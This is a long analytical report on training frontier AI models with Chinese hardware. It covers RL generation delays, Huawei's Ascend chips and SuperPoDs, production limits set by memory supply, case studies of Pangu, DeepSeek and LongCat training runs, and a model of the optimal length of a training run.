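Running more copies of a model doesn't shorten the wait for a long answer in reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers and has to finish each token before it can start the next, whereas in pre-training the text already exists, so the chips can process all its tokens at once. An answer of 100,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second takes 33 minutes. In synchronous training, the lab waits for every answer in a batch before it updates the model. If each batch contains one answer of that length, 1,000 updates take at least 23 days.

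*DORA* (2026), by Hu, Liu and colleagues who work on Meituan's LongCat models, reports that generating answers takes up 50–80% of each step. The longest answers are often more than ten times the typical length. They are also among the most useful for training, because they contain the most reasoning, so a lab can't just throw them away. By the end of a batch, when only the longest answers are unfinished, almost all the chips are idle. In one test in *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026), the useful arithmetic per GPU fell by 99% between the beginning and the end of generation.

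*TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) measured the same problem on Huawei's Ascend 910C. In every workload tested, the longest answer determined how long the step took. Even a scheduler that knew the length of every answer in advance saved almost no time.

Extra chips can speed up a long answer a little. In the Ascend tests, a group of chips generated each answer half as fast when it handled 256 at once as when it handled only one, so spreading the answers over more groups could at most double the speed. A lab can also split the model across more chips so that they read its parameters in parallel, but the chips then have to exchange results for every token.

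The wait is longer on a weaker chip like the 950DT because it has only half the GB300's memory bandwidth. If the GB300 generated 50 tokens per second and the 950DT generated 25, the minimum wait would rise from 23 days to 46.

Asynchronous training removes much of the delay. In DORA, Meituan's system, each update starts as soon as enough answers are ready. Longer answers continue under the version of the model that began them and count towards a later update. The lab limits how many versions can be active at once. With a limit of four, the model can go through four updates in the time one 33-minute answer takes, and the 23 days shrink to about six. Hu and colleagues report that DORA made training up to 2.1 times as fast overall in tests on public benchmarks. In production, on thousands of accelerators, it sped up generation by up to 6.2 times. DeepSeek has also switched to asynchronous training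 for nearly all its reinforcement learning, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

The drawback of asynchronous training is that the model learns from answers written by an older version of itself. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this often requires corrections to the training method. Raising the limit on how old the answers can be saves more time but makes them more outdated. Asynchronous training also leaves some chips idle. Gholipour and colleagues found that the chips writing answers were idle 17% of the time in synchronous training and 27% when the system accepted answers up to two updates old.

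### Huawei's SuperPoDs

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them at high speed. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips, and any two can exchange data at 900 gigabytes per second. Outside the rack, the speed drops to 100 gigabytes per second. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks at 400 gigabytes per second, and all the chips can communicate at full speed at the same time.

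The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026, links 8,192 Ascend 950s. At eight to ten 950DTs per GB300, a whole SuperPoD would do the work of 11 to 14 Nvidia racks. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend chips would need about six SuperPoDs. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* says Huawei's connection technology should eventually link up to a million chips.

At this size, Huawei can no longer give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. Epoch AI describes a layered network, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods in a SuperPoD. Neighbouring chips have the fastest connections, while data for a distant chip passes through several shared links that may be congested. A chip can send data into the network at the advertised terabyte per second, but the data may not arrive that fast. Huawei hasn't published the figures that would show how much traffic the whole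 system can carry.

Large Nvidia clusters also have layered networks. In Meta's network, a message to another building takes 30 times as long as one within a rack. Labs therefore keep tensor parallelism, which needs constant exchanges, among nearby chips and use the slower links for data parallelism. The SuperPoD should suit mixture-of-experts models, because a lab can spread the experts over many chips and the messages between them are small. Good software could then make up for much of the individual chips' weakness, but Epoch AI sees too little evidence from real workloads to assume that it will.

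The larger network also needs more switches and optical parts, which use power and can fail. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix 384 draws about 560 kilowatts, nearly four times as much as Nvidia's GB200 rack, while doing less than twice as much arithmetic. At that rate, 50,000 chips would need 73 megawatts and 200,000 would need about 290. China is expanding its power supply rapidly, which makes the extra demand more of an expense than a barrier, so Aschenbrenner's argument holds up well on electricity, though much less well on chips.

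### How many chips can Huawei make?

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. On paper, Huawei's output would match the computing power of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's that of 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power. To match Nvidia with the same mix of Ascends, Huawei would have to make about 39 million.

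The bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms stockpiled over 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls took effect at the end of 2024, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up what remains in 2026. CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in volume. The shortage determines which chips Huawei can build:

| Chip | Estimated production in 2026 | Memory |
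|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that isn't HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 240,000 with Chinese HBM, 80,000 with smuggled HBM |

The 950DT, about a fifth of the total, is the only new chip that Huawei intends for training. A lab short of chips might still try to pre-train on the 950PR, the inference version, which makes up half of the total. Its ratio of memory bandwidth (1.6 terabytes per second) to FP8 speed is about the same as the H100's. It would be a poor choice for generating long answers during reinforcement learning, a task at which the 950DT is 2.5 times as fast on paper.

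Supply will improve, but Nvidia's output is growing too. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei relied on Chinese HBM alone, its computing output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, it would reach only about 11%. By then memory will be less of a constraint, and the weakness of each chip will account for more of the gap. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

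To train one large model, however, a lab needs enough chips in one place, not enough to match Nvidia's output. In the leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder Liang reportedly said that training a model on the scale of today's largest would take around 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s, according to Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*. The Lowdown, a newsletter that translated part of the transcript, warns that Liang has not confirmed it.

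If the chips are 950DTs, 200,000 is over 60% of Huawei's production for 2026. That figure is probably also too low, because it is based on the same four-to-one ratio, which suits inference better than pre-training. At eight to ten Ascends per GB300, Liang would need 400,000 to 500,000 to match 50,000 GB300s, more than Huawei will make in 2026. Under the assumptions behind the 49-day estimate, a run the size of Grok 4 would take 257 days on 200,000 Ascends, compared with 104 days on 50,000 GB300s.

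DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia alone would take half of the year's supply of Huawei's 950DT chips, and other Chinese labs want them too. Liang complained to investors that China spreads its resources across far too many companies building foundation models, while the United States has perhaps three. He expects only three or four Chinese companies to remain in real competition. With fewer labs sharing Huawei's output, each could build a larger cluster.

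## Which large models have been trained on weaker chips, and how did it go?

Chinese developers have completed at least two pre-training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP on Chinese chips: Huawei's Pangu Ultra in 2025 and Meituan's LongCat 2.0 in 2026. Both runs took several times as many chips as they would have with Nvidia hardware, and LongCat 2.0 scored below the leading models on third-party benchmarks. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025 and failed. No publicly known run on Chinese chips has reached 10²⁶ FLOP.

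### Running, post-training and pre-training

Press reports often mix up running a model on Chinese chips, post-training it on them and pre-training it on them. Running a model is the least demanding because each copy needs only a small group of chips, and if one group fails, the others keep working. Most of the computing in reinforcement learning also consists of running the model. Fine-tuning is harder because the chips must synchronize every update to the parameters, but a thousand chips can be enough. Pre-training is a much tougher test of the hardware and software because thousands or tens of thousands of chips must stay synchronized for weeks.

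| Model | Date | Work on Chinese chips | Number of chips | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | April 2025 | Pre-training | 8,192 | Completed, 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | May 2025 | All training stages | About 6,000 | Completed at 30% utilization |
| DeepSeek R2 | 2025 | Training, stage unknown | Undisclosed | Failed |
| GLM-Image | January 2026 | All training stages | Undisclosed | Completed, but a small model |
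| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | Inference, possibly some training | Undisclosed | Accounts conflict |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | June 2026 | Post-training by a Huawei-led team | 1,000 | Completed |
| LongCat 2.0 | June 2026 | All training stages and inference | Over 50,000 | Completed, about 10²⁵ FLOP |
| DeepSeek V5 | 2027 | Pre-training | Undisclosed | Planned |

### Huawei's Pangu models

Huawei published reports on two large training runs in the spring of 2025. Pangu Ultra is a dense model, so every token passes through all 135 billion parameters. Huawei trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips and reported utilization of more than 50%. If these were Ascend 910Bs, which peak at 0.3 to 0.4 PFLOP/s, the run would have taken 75 to 100 days without interruptions.

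High utilization is easier to reach with a dense model because the chips don't have to send tokens between experts. Huawei's next model, Pangu Ultra MoE, has 718 billion parameters and uses about 39 billion for each token. It reached 30% utilization on about 6,000 chips, and Tech Buzz China and Cunningham use the 30% figure in their estimates for other Ascend clusters.

Huawei's Pangu team started at 18.9% utilization on about 4,000 chips (*Pangu Ultra MoE*, 2025). Messages between chips took too long, memory was short, and some experts received far more tokens than others. The team rerouted most of the traffic over the fast links inside each server. They saved memory by recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them, and by moving others to the host computer's memory. They also relocated busy experts to balance the load across chips. A better pipeline schedule cut idle time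 from 19% to 10.5%. By the end, each chip processed 60% more tokens per second.

The team also designed the model around the chip. They simulated about 10,000 designs instead of testing each one on hardware, and the simulator predicted how long a training step would take to within about 11%. The design they chose has 61 layers and trained nearly 15% faster in simulation than the same design with 66. Its dimensions are multiples of 256 because the Ascend multiplies matrices in blocks of 16 by 16 numbers.

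DeepSeek-V3, a model of nearly the same size, was trained on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that 2,048 H800s processed a trillion tokens in 3.7 days. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips. At 1.46 million tokens per second, Huawei's 6,000 Ascends took 7.9 days to process as many. Each H800 therefore did the work of about six Ascends, although its theoretical 16-bit speed is only about three times that of a 910B. DeepSeek's use of 8-bit arithmetic (FP8) explains part of the difference.

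The Pangu results come from Huawei, which sells the Ascend chips. In July 2025 an anonymous analysis alleged that Huawei had built a smaller model, Pangu Pro MoE, from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Huawei denied it. A developer that starts from another company's model skips most of the pre-training, so a model built that way would be weak evidence of what Ascends can do.

### DeepSeek's failed attempt with R2

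DeepSeek had less success with Huawei's Ascend chips. After it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, Chinese authorities encouraged it to use Ascends for the successor, R2, according to the Financial Times in August 2025. Huawei sent a team of engineers to help, but technical problems persisted and DeepSeek never managed a successful training run on the chips. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. These problems delayed R2's launch, which had been planned for May 2025, as did labelling the training data, which took longer than expected.

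Industry insiders told the newspaper that Chinese chips were less stable than Nvidia's, with slower links and worse software. Immature software can make the instability harder to fix, because engineers may struggle to tell whether a fault lies in a chip, a cable or their own code. DeepSeek had also tuned much of its code by hand for Nvidia's chips and couldn't reuse that work on Chinese ones.

Neither company has published how many chips the attempt used, how far it got, or whether it was pre-training or reinforcement learning, so it is hard to say which of these problems was decisive. But DeepSeek was struggling around the time Huawei published its Pangu results. Ascends could evidently handle a large run when Huawei's own engineers designed the model, tuned the software and ran the cluster, but lending some of those engineers to DeepSeek wasn't enough to make its run succeed.

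### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 and said it had optimized the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei promised to support the model on its Ascend 950 systems. According to a later Reuters report, which Tech Buzz China and Cunningham cite, DeepSeek had also done some of the training on Ascends, but Huawei didn't say which stage. However, *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) reports that V4-Pro, the larger version, used Chinese chips only for inference. Both accounts could be right if the Ascends generated synthetic data or attempts for reinforcement learning, since generating these is inference but also part of training.

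DeepSeek probably didn't pre-train V4 on Ascends. The 910C lacks native support for FP8, and the training version of the 950 wasn't due until months after V4 came out. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that DeepSeek's reported allocation of 16,000 Ascends could plausibly serve its users and do much of its post-training. They find no evidence that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei hardware.

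In June 2026 a Huawei-led team said it had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The Shenzhen government called this full-parameter post-training, which means adjusting the whole model instead of training a small add-on. The chips have enough memory for that. At 16 bytes per parameter, a common rule of thumb, the model and the values used to update it take up about 26 terabytes, and the 1,000 chips have 128 terabytes in total.

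Pre-training such a model on the same cluster would be impractical. At 30% utilization, 1,000 910Cs would take 16 months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, even if nothing broke. Feng (2026) reported on the same project in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* and judged that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at inference but were still struggling with training.

### Zhipu's models

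Zhipu, another Chinese developer, announced in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image entirely on Ascend servers using Huawei's software framework, MindSpore. GLM-Image is an image generator with about 16 billion parameters, much smaller than a frontier language model. When Zhipu released its large language model GLM-5 a month later, some online reports said it had also been trained on Ascend chips. But Zhipu had mentioned Ascend and other Chinese chips for inference.

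### LongCat 2.0

Meituan's LongCat 2.0, released on 30 June 2026, is the strongest evidence that a Huawei customer can pre-train a large model. Meituan used more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators for both pre-training and inference. It didn't name the supplier, but Shen notes that it credited HCCL, the Huawei library that moves data between Ascend chips, with making the training more stable.

Meituan hasn't given the exact length of the run or its utilization. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that it took about 33 days on 50,000 chips, assuming 30% utilization and, it seems, 75% uptime. At 40% uptime, the low end of their range, it would have taken 62 days. Meituan's own figures support the shorter time. *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026) reports that the cluster processed more than a trillion tokens a day once it was running steadily. At that rate, 35 trillion tokens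 take about 35 days. *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (Tabbit, 2026), a summary of Meituan's account, says the pre-training took more than a month.

Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, refers to "millions of accelerator-hours", which is an understatement: 35 days on 50,000 chips comes to 42 million.

A trillion tokens a day works out to 3.3 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP per second, or 0.067 PFLOP/s per accelerator, which is roughly a fifth of an Ascend 910B's peak speed. Each accelerator processed about 20 million tokens a day, almost the same as in Huawei's run of Pangu Ultra MoE, but did about a quarter more arithmetic per token. Both figures are more believable because they come from different developers and agree.

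The 10,000 H100-class chips in the earlier worked example would need 39 days for a run of this size. Meituan therefore needed about five accelerators for each H100-class chip to finish in a similar time. About 3,000 GB300s could also have finished in about that time, if each averaged the 1.1 PFLOP/s implied by Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's estimate.

### Which chips did Meituan use?

Meituan's accelerators had less than 80 gigabytes of memory, so Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think they were Ascend 910Bs, which have 64 gigabytes, or similar chips. Tabbit reports that online commentators have guessed the 910C, which has 128 gigabytes.

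The two guesses may be compatible. A 910C contains two processors with 64 gigabytes each, and software can treat them as separate devices. Meituan connected its machines in superpods of up to 48. With eight 910Cs per machine, that would make 384 chips, the same number as in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384. If Meituan counted processors, its 50,000 accelerators would be about 25,000 910Cs. Each chip would then compare about twice as well with Nvidia's, though Meituan would still have needed the same amount of silicon.

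### How Meituan fitted the model to the chips

Many of LongCat's features reduce arithmetic or memory traffic. It is a sparse mixture-of-experts model with "zero-computation experts" that pass easy tokens on without processing them, so the number of active parameters varies between 33 and 56 billion. A separate table of 135 billion parameters stores information about common sequences of up to five tokens, so the chips can look it up instead of calculating it.

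For long texts, LongCat's attention mechanism uses only the most relevant passages. Meituan arranged the selected data so that the chips read it in continuous blocks, which is faster than collecting scattered pieces. Neighbouring layers tend to need the same passages, so they share one selection.

To divide the work among the chips, Meituan combined the usual ways of splitting a training run with a new one for the large lookup table. It also arranged the cluster so that machines within a superpod were fully interconnected, which raised pre-training throughput by about 30%. To save memory, it recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them, and automatically moved data off the chips when they ran out of space.

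A chip that silently produces wrong numbers can be worse than one that crashes, because the error spreads to other chips the next time they exchange data. These errors are hard to spot because even healthy chips give slightly different results if they add rounded numbers in a different order. Meituan wrote routines that always add in the same order, so if engineers repeat a calculation and get a different answer, they know something is faulty. The system also checked for flipped bits in memory, routed traffic around broken links and stress-tested repaired links before using them again.

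Meituan reports that it completed the run without ever having to return to an earlier version of the model because training had gone wrong. 杨 also credits the LongCat team with cutting daily failures by over 70% and raising utilization by half. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham attribute the same two figures to Huawei, so the three accounts probably describe one joint effort and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

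Meituan had been adapting its work to Chinese chips since 2023, according to 王 in *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练*. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes an earlier model with 560 billion parameters, which Meituan trained on over 20 trillion tokens within 30 days, using accelerators it didn't identify. That run used about a third of LongCat 2.0's compute.

### How good are the results?

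In Meituan's own tests, LongCat 2.0 was close to the frontier in programming. It scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software engineering tasks, compared with 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 54.2 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it trailed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on several tests of web research, science questions and following instructions, according to Tabbit. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham report that third-party benchmarks placed it below the leading models, around the level of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

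The weaker results may not be due to the chips. A lab that used 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s, with the same data and design, would have trained the same model with the same scores. Weak chips lower a model's quality indirectly, by limiting how much compute the developer can use and how many ideas it can test before training.

By the formula, training the trillion-parameter LongCat 2.0 took no more compute than training Pangu Ultra a year earlier. The advance was that Meituan, a customer rather than a chipmaker, did it on a cluster six times as large and finished in about a month. Meituan has shown that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP is practical on Chinese chips, but it has published no costs, so we don't know whether such a run is cheap. It also needed far more accelerators to match the speed of an H100-class cluster.

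Meituan followed up on 2 November 2026 with LongCat 2.5, which has the same number of parameters and can also process images. According to *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破* (秦, 2026), the company again did all the training on Chinese hardware. It isn't clear that this involved a second full pre-training run. Meituan describes the model as building on LongCat 2.0, and the new training included several trillion tokens of long texts.

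Memory was still a problem. Meituan rearranged how the chips share parameters and data so that most of the traffic stayed inside a superpod. In one fine-tuning test on long texts, this raised throughput per chip by 86% compared with a standard method.

Meituan reports that LongCat 2.5 scores between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 on several benchmarks. Anthropic released those models in May and July, according to Caixin's *美团迭代国产芯片训练模型 模型主要服务公司主业* (2026). 智东西's *美团发1.6万亿参数新模型，通用Agent测试超Opus-5，国产芯特别优化* (2026) reports that LongCat 2.5 scored 38.5 on Terminal Bench v4.0, a test of command-line work, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but behind Opus 5. If outside tests confirm these scores, the capability gap is smaller than it appeared from LongCat 2.0.

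### How mature is Huawei's software?

Much of CUDA's advantage comes from the code people have already written for it. A developer who needs a fast matrix multiplication or a way to send tokens to experts can usually find a tested routine. The Pangu and LongCat teams had to build or rework many of these routines for Ascend, which is one reason their projects needed so much preparation.

DeepSeek has begun to fill the gap. In September 2026 it adapted several libraries for Ascend, including DeepGEMM for multiplying matrices, DeepEP for moving tokens between experts and FlashMLA for attention. It also added support for TileLang, a language for writing such routines. According to Shan and Patel, Huawei supplies chips that DeepSeek can't get elsewhere, and in return DeepSeek supplies the demanding workloads and engineering that Huawei needs to prove its hardware. They expect DeepSeek to rely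 mainly on Huawei's system by 2028, and possibly by 2027.

Huawei's software seems less mature for training than they say. Huawei raised Pangu Ultra MoE's utilization from 18.9% to 30% through better software and model design, and Meituan reports an improvement of about 50%. These are large gains, but Nvidia also made its GB200s about 50% faster on DeepSeek-V3 by improving its software. Huawei has to improve faster than Nvidia to catch up, and these examples don't show that it does.

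A better test is how easily a new customer can get a large training run to work. DeepSeek failed in 2025, even with help from Huawei's engineers, while Meituan succeeded in 2026 after three years of adaptation. Huawei's software is therefore good enough for a patient developer with a strong engineering team, but probably not for one that wants to move an existing Nvidia project to Ascend in a few weeks.

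Labs can't easily expand an Ascend cluster with other Chinese chips either. Cambricon alone shipped an estimated 142,000 accelerators in 2025, but each manufacturer has its own software, communication system and number formats. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham found little public evidence of anyone training a single model across several brands. Labs can still use the other chips for inference and smaller experiments, which leaves more Ascends for the main training run.

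### The plan for DeepSeek V5

On 3 November 2026, the Chinese outlet STAR Market Daily reported, citing several industry sources, that DeepSeek would try again and train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The plan includes pre-training, according to 东方财富网's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026). Until now, Ascends have mainly run DeepSeek's finished models, starting with the first large deployment around the Chinese New Year of 2025. According to Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026), the Ascend 950 would be the core training hardware, and training could take place in 2027.

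DeepSeek is in a better position than it was with R2. The Ascend 950 supports FP8, and DeepSeek's own libraries now run on Ascend. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 to 100,000 chips of the 950 class, available for much of a year, could be enough to develop a model the size of Kimi K3, including the experiments. DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia would have at least 160,000.

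A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take that site an estimated 64 days, would be about ten times as large as the training runs for Pangu Ultra or LongCat 2.0. The 950 has no published record of large training runs. If it is only the "core" hardware, DeepSeek could still do part of the pre-training on Nvidia chips.

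## How long can a training run be before it pays to start later instead?

A training run longer than about eight or nine months usually gives a worse result than one that starts later, with better chips and methods, and finishes on the same day. That limit comes from a simple model and could be anywhere from three months to a year and a half, depending on how fast algorithms improve. Weaker chips barely change it, so a lab with slower hardware should plan a smaller run rather than a much longer one.

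### The cost of starting early

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) calculates when a researcher with a large computation should buy a computer. It assumes that the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months. Under that assumption, someone with a 41-month job could wait a year, buy a faster machine and still finish three months before a colleague who had started immediately. For any job shorter than 26 months, the researcher finishes soonest by starting immediately.

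Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) applied this reasoning to AI in *The longest training run*, but fixed the deadline instead of the amount of work. A lab with a set budget wants to do as much computation as possible by a certain date. If it waits to start, it can buy better chips but has less time to use them.

Suppose the speed that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate *g* per year. (This is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, so growth of 35% a year means *g* = ln 1.35 = 0.30.) A run of *L* years has to start *L* years before the deadline, when chips are worse by a factor of e^(−*gL*). Multiplying speed by duration gives:

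**computation by the deadline ∝ L × e^(−gL)**

The slope of this curve is proportional to (1 − *gL*) × e^(−*gL*), which is zero when *gL* = 1. The most productive run therefore has this length:

**best length = 1 ÷ g**

Suppose a lab plans a ten-month run. Starting a month later would cut its running time by a tenth, so the delay is worthwhile only if a month's progress makes training at least a tenth more efficient.

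Sevilla and colleagues used an estimate that chip performance per dollar doubles every 2.46 years. That makes *g* 0.28 and the best length 3.6 years, far longer than any known run. This calculation includes only improvements in chips, but other things also improve while a lab waits.

### Adding algorithms and budgets

A lab that starts later can also use better algorithms, which get more out of every FLOP. The model adds their rate of improvement to the other growth rates in *g*. Sevilla and colleagues took this rate from image recognition, where the compute needed for a given result had fallen 44-fold in seven years. This adds 0.54 to *g* and reduces the best run length to 1.2 years.

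Budgets were growing even faster, at a rate of 1.03 a year, so a lab that waited could also expect more money. With all three rates included, the best length is 6.5 months. (Parts of the article still give 2.5 months, which is left over from a calculation error that Epoch AI corrected in 2023.)

The 6.5-month figure applies to a lab that buys all its chips on the first day. If the lab can add chips during the run, it doesn't have to delay the start to benefit from a growing budget. With only hardware and budgets in the model, the best length then goes back up to 3.6 years.

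Algorithms are different, because a lab largely commits to them when the run begins. In May 2026, Epoch AI added a case in which the lab can add chips during the run but can't change its algorithms. If *h*, *b* and *a* are the growth rates of hardware, budgets and algorithms, the best length *L* solves this equation:

**(1 + a ÷ (b + h)) × hL + (ab ÷ (b + h)²) × (e^((b + h)L) − 1) = 1**

With the 2022 growth rates, *L* is 0.85 years, or 10.2 months. Much of the money becomes available late in the run, so starting earlier adds little computation, but it means all the chips added later must run older algorithms.

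| What improves over time | Can the lab add chips during the run? | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | No | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and budgets | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | No | 1.2 years |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | Yes | 10.2 months |
| Hardware and budgets | No | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | No | 6.5 months |

### Newer growth rates

Emberson and Edelman (2025), in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, updated the model for Epoch AI. They estimated that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, which gives:

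**1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1 ÷ (1.10 + 0.30) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months**

Emberson and Edelman's 90% confidence interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months. They left out budget growth because labs can add new chips during a run. But the case from May 2026 shows that growing budgets still favor a later start when the algorithms can't change. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. If budgets grow at that rate, and the other two rates are Emberson and Edelman's, the equation above gives 6.4 months.

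The hardware estimate matters less. Epoch AI's data on chip sales show that performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, which would shorten the 8.6-month limit to 8.0 months. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that the 16-bit speed of these GPUs has doubled every 1.43 years, while their prices have doubled about every five years. This implies that speed per dollar has grown by about 41% a year, which is between the other two estimates.

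Most of the uncertainty is about how fast algorithms improve. The threefold figure is close to the estimate in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halves roughly every eight months. In February 2026, Anson Ho guessed tenfold a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher rate for reaching a capability level that another model has already reached.

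Other estimates are much lower. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) estimates progress of about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held constant. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) estimates only 30% a year for the core learning algorithm, although its author has no experience training language models.

| Algorithmic progress per year | What the estimate covers | Best run length, with hardware improving 49% a year |
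|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Core learning algorithm | 18 months |
| 1.6-fold | Algorithms at fixed data and model size | 14 months |
| 3-fold | Pre-training | 8.0 months |
| 10-fold | All training, including data and post-training | 4.4 months |
| 60-fold | Catching up with an existing capability level | 2.7 months |

These estimates measure different things, and only the progress that a lab misses by starting early should count in the model. Ho thinks most of the improvement comes from better data, and his figure includes post-training, which happens after the long pre-training run. A lab can still use the latest post-training methods on a model it began training a year earlier, and it can change some of the data during the run. The tenfold and sixtyfold rates therefore understate the best length for a run. The lowest rates probably overstate it, because a lab can't add every improvement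 in data late in the run. A limit of eight or nine months is a reasonable middle estimate, but the evidence doesn't rule out a year or more.

### How long do real runs take?

Emberson and Edelman found that the training time of frontier language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. If that continued, the longest runs would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Across notable models of all kinds, training time has grown more slowly, by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010.

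However, Epoch AI's list of training times shows that most of the increase among the largest models came before 2023:

| Model | Published | Training compute | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 15 days |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 38 days |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 64 days |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 95 days |
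| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 100 days |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 90 days |

Grok-3 used 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 but took slightly less time to train, so all the growth in compute came from more and faster chips. A trend in training time that reaches the limit in May 2027 would have been at about 120 days when Grok-3 came out.

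The list ends in July 2025, so it can't show whether the largest runs have become longer since. Meituan's LongCat 2.0, from 2026, trained for only about 35 days, but its run was much smaller than Grok-3's.

### Why three months may be enough

Labs that stop well short of the limit lose relatively little effective compute, which counts the gains from better algorithms as well as the FLOP, because the curve is quite flat around its peak. A run that lasts *x* times the best length achieves *x* × e^(1 − *x*) of the maximum effective compute.

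| Run length ÷ best length | Months, if the best length is 8.6 | Share of the best result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.1 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 82% |
| 1 | 8.6 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 13 | 91% |
| 2 | 17 | 74% |
| 3 | 26 | 41% |
| 4 | 34 | 20% |

A 90-day run achieves 66% of the effective compute of an 8.6-month run, which is the best length. To meet the same deadline, the lab would have to start the longer run earlier, with older algorithms. It would get about 2.5 times as many FLOP but only about 50% more effective compute, and it would occupy its chips for almost three times as long.

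Training for somewhat longer than the optimum also loses little. A lab that needs 13 months because its cluster is slow loses only 9% compared with the best plan, but at 26 months it would lose more than half.

### What weaker chips change

Sevilla and colleagues don't discuss labs with weaker chips, but extending their model is straightforward. If a lab's chips do 1/*k* as much work per dollar as the best ones, the formula becomes:

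**computation by the deadline ∝ (1 ÷ k) × L × e^(−gL)**

The handicap *k* lowers the whole curve without moving its peak, so the best run length depends on how fast a lab's hardware improves, not on how good it is. By the earlier estimates, a buyer of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs pays four to five times as much as a buyer of Nvidia's B300s for the same pre-training speed. With the same budget and deadline, both should train for 8.6 months, but the Ascend buyer would end up with a quarter to a fifth of the Nvidia buyer's compute.

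Extra time can't close a gap of that size. If both labs normally trained for 90 days, the Ascend buyer could start earlier, extend its run to 8.6 months and increase its effective compute by a factor of 1.5. Starting even earlier would make the result worse.

A constant lag in years has the same effect as a constant handicap. If Nvidia's chips keep doubling in speed every 1.43 years and Huawei stays four years behind, each Ascend will be about a seventh as fast as the Nvidia chip of the same year. The Ascends improve at the same rate as Nvidia's chips, so a lab that uses them has the same reason to wait.

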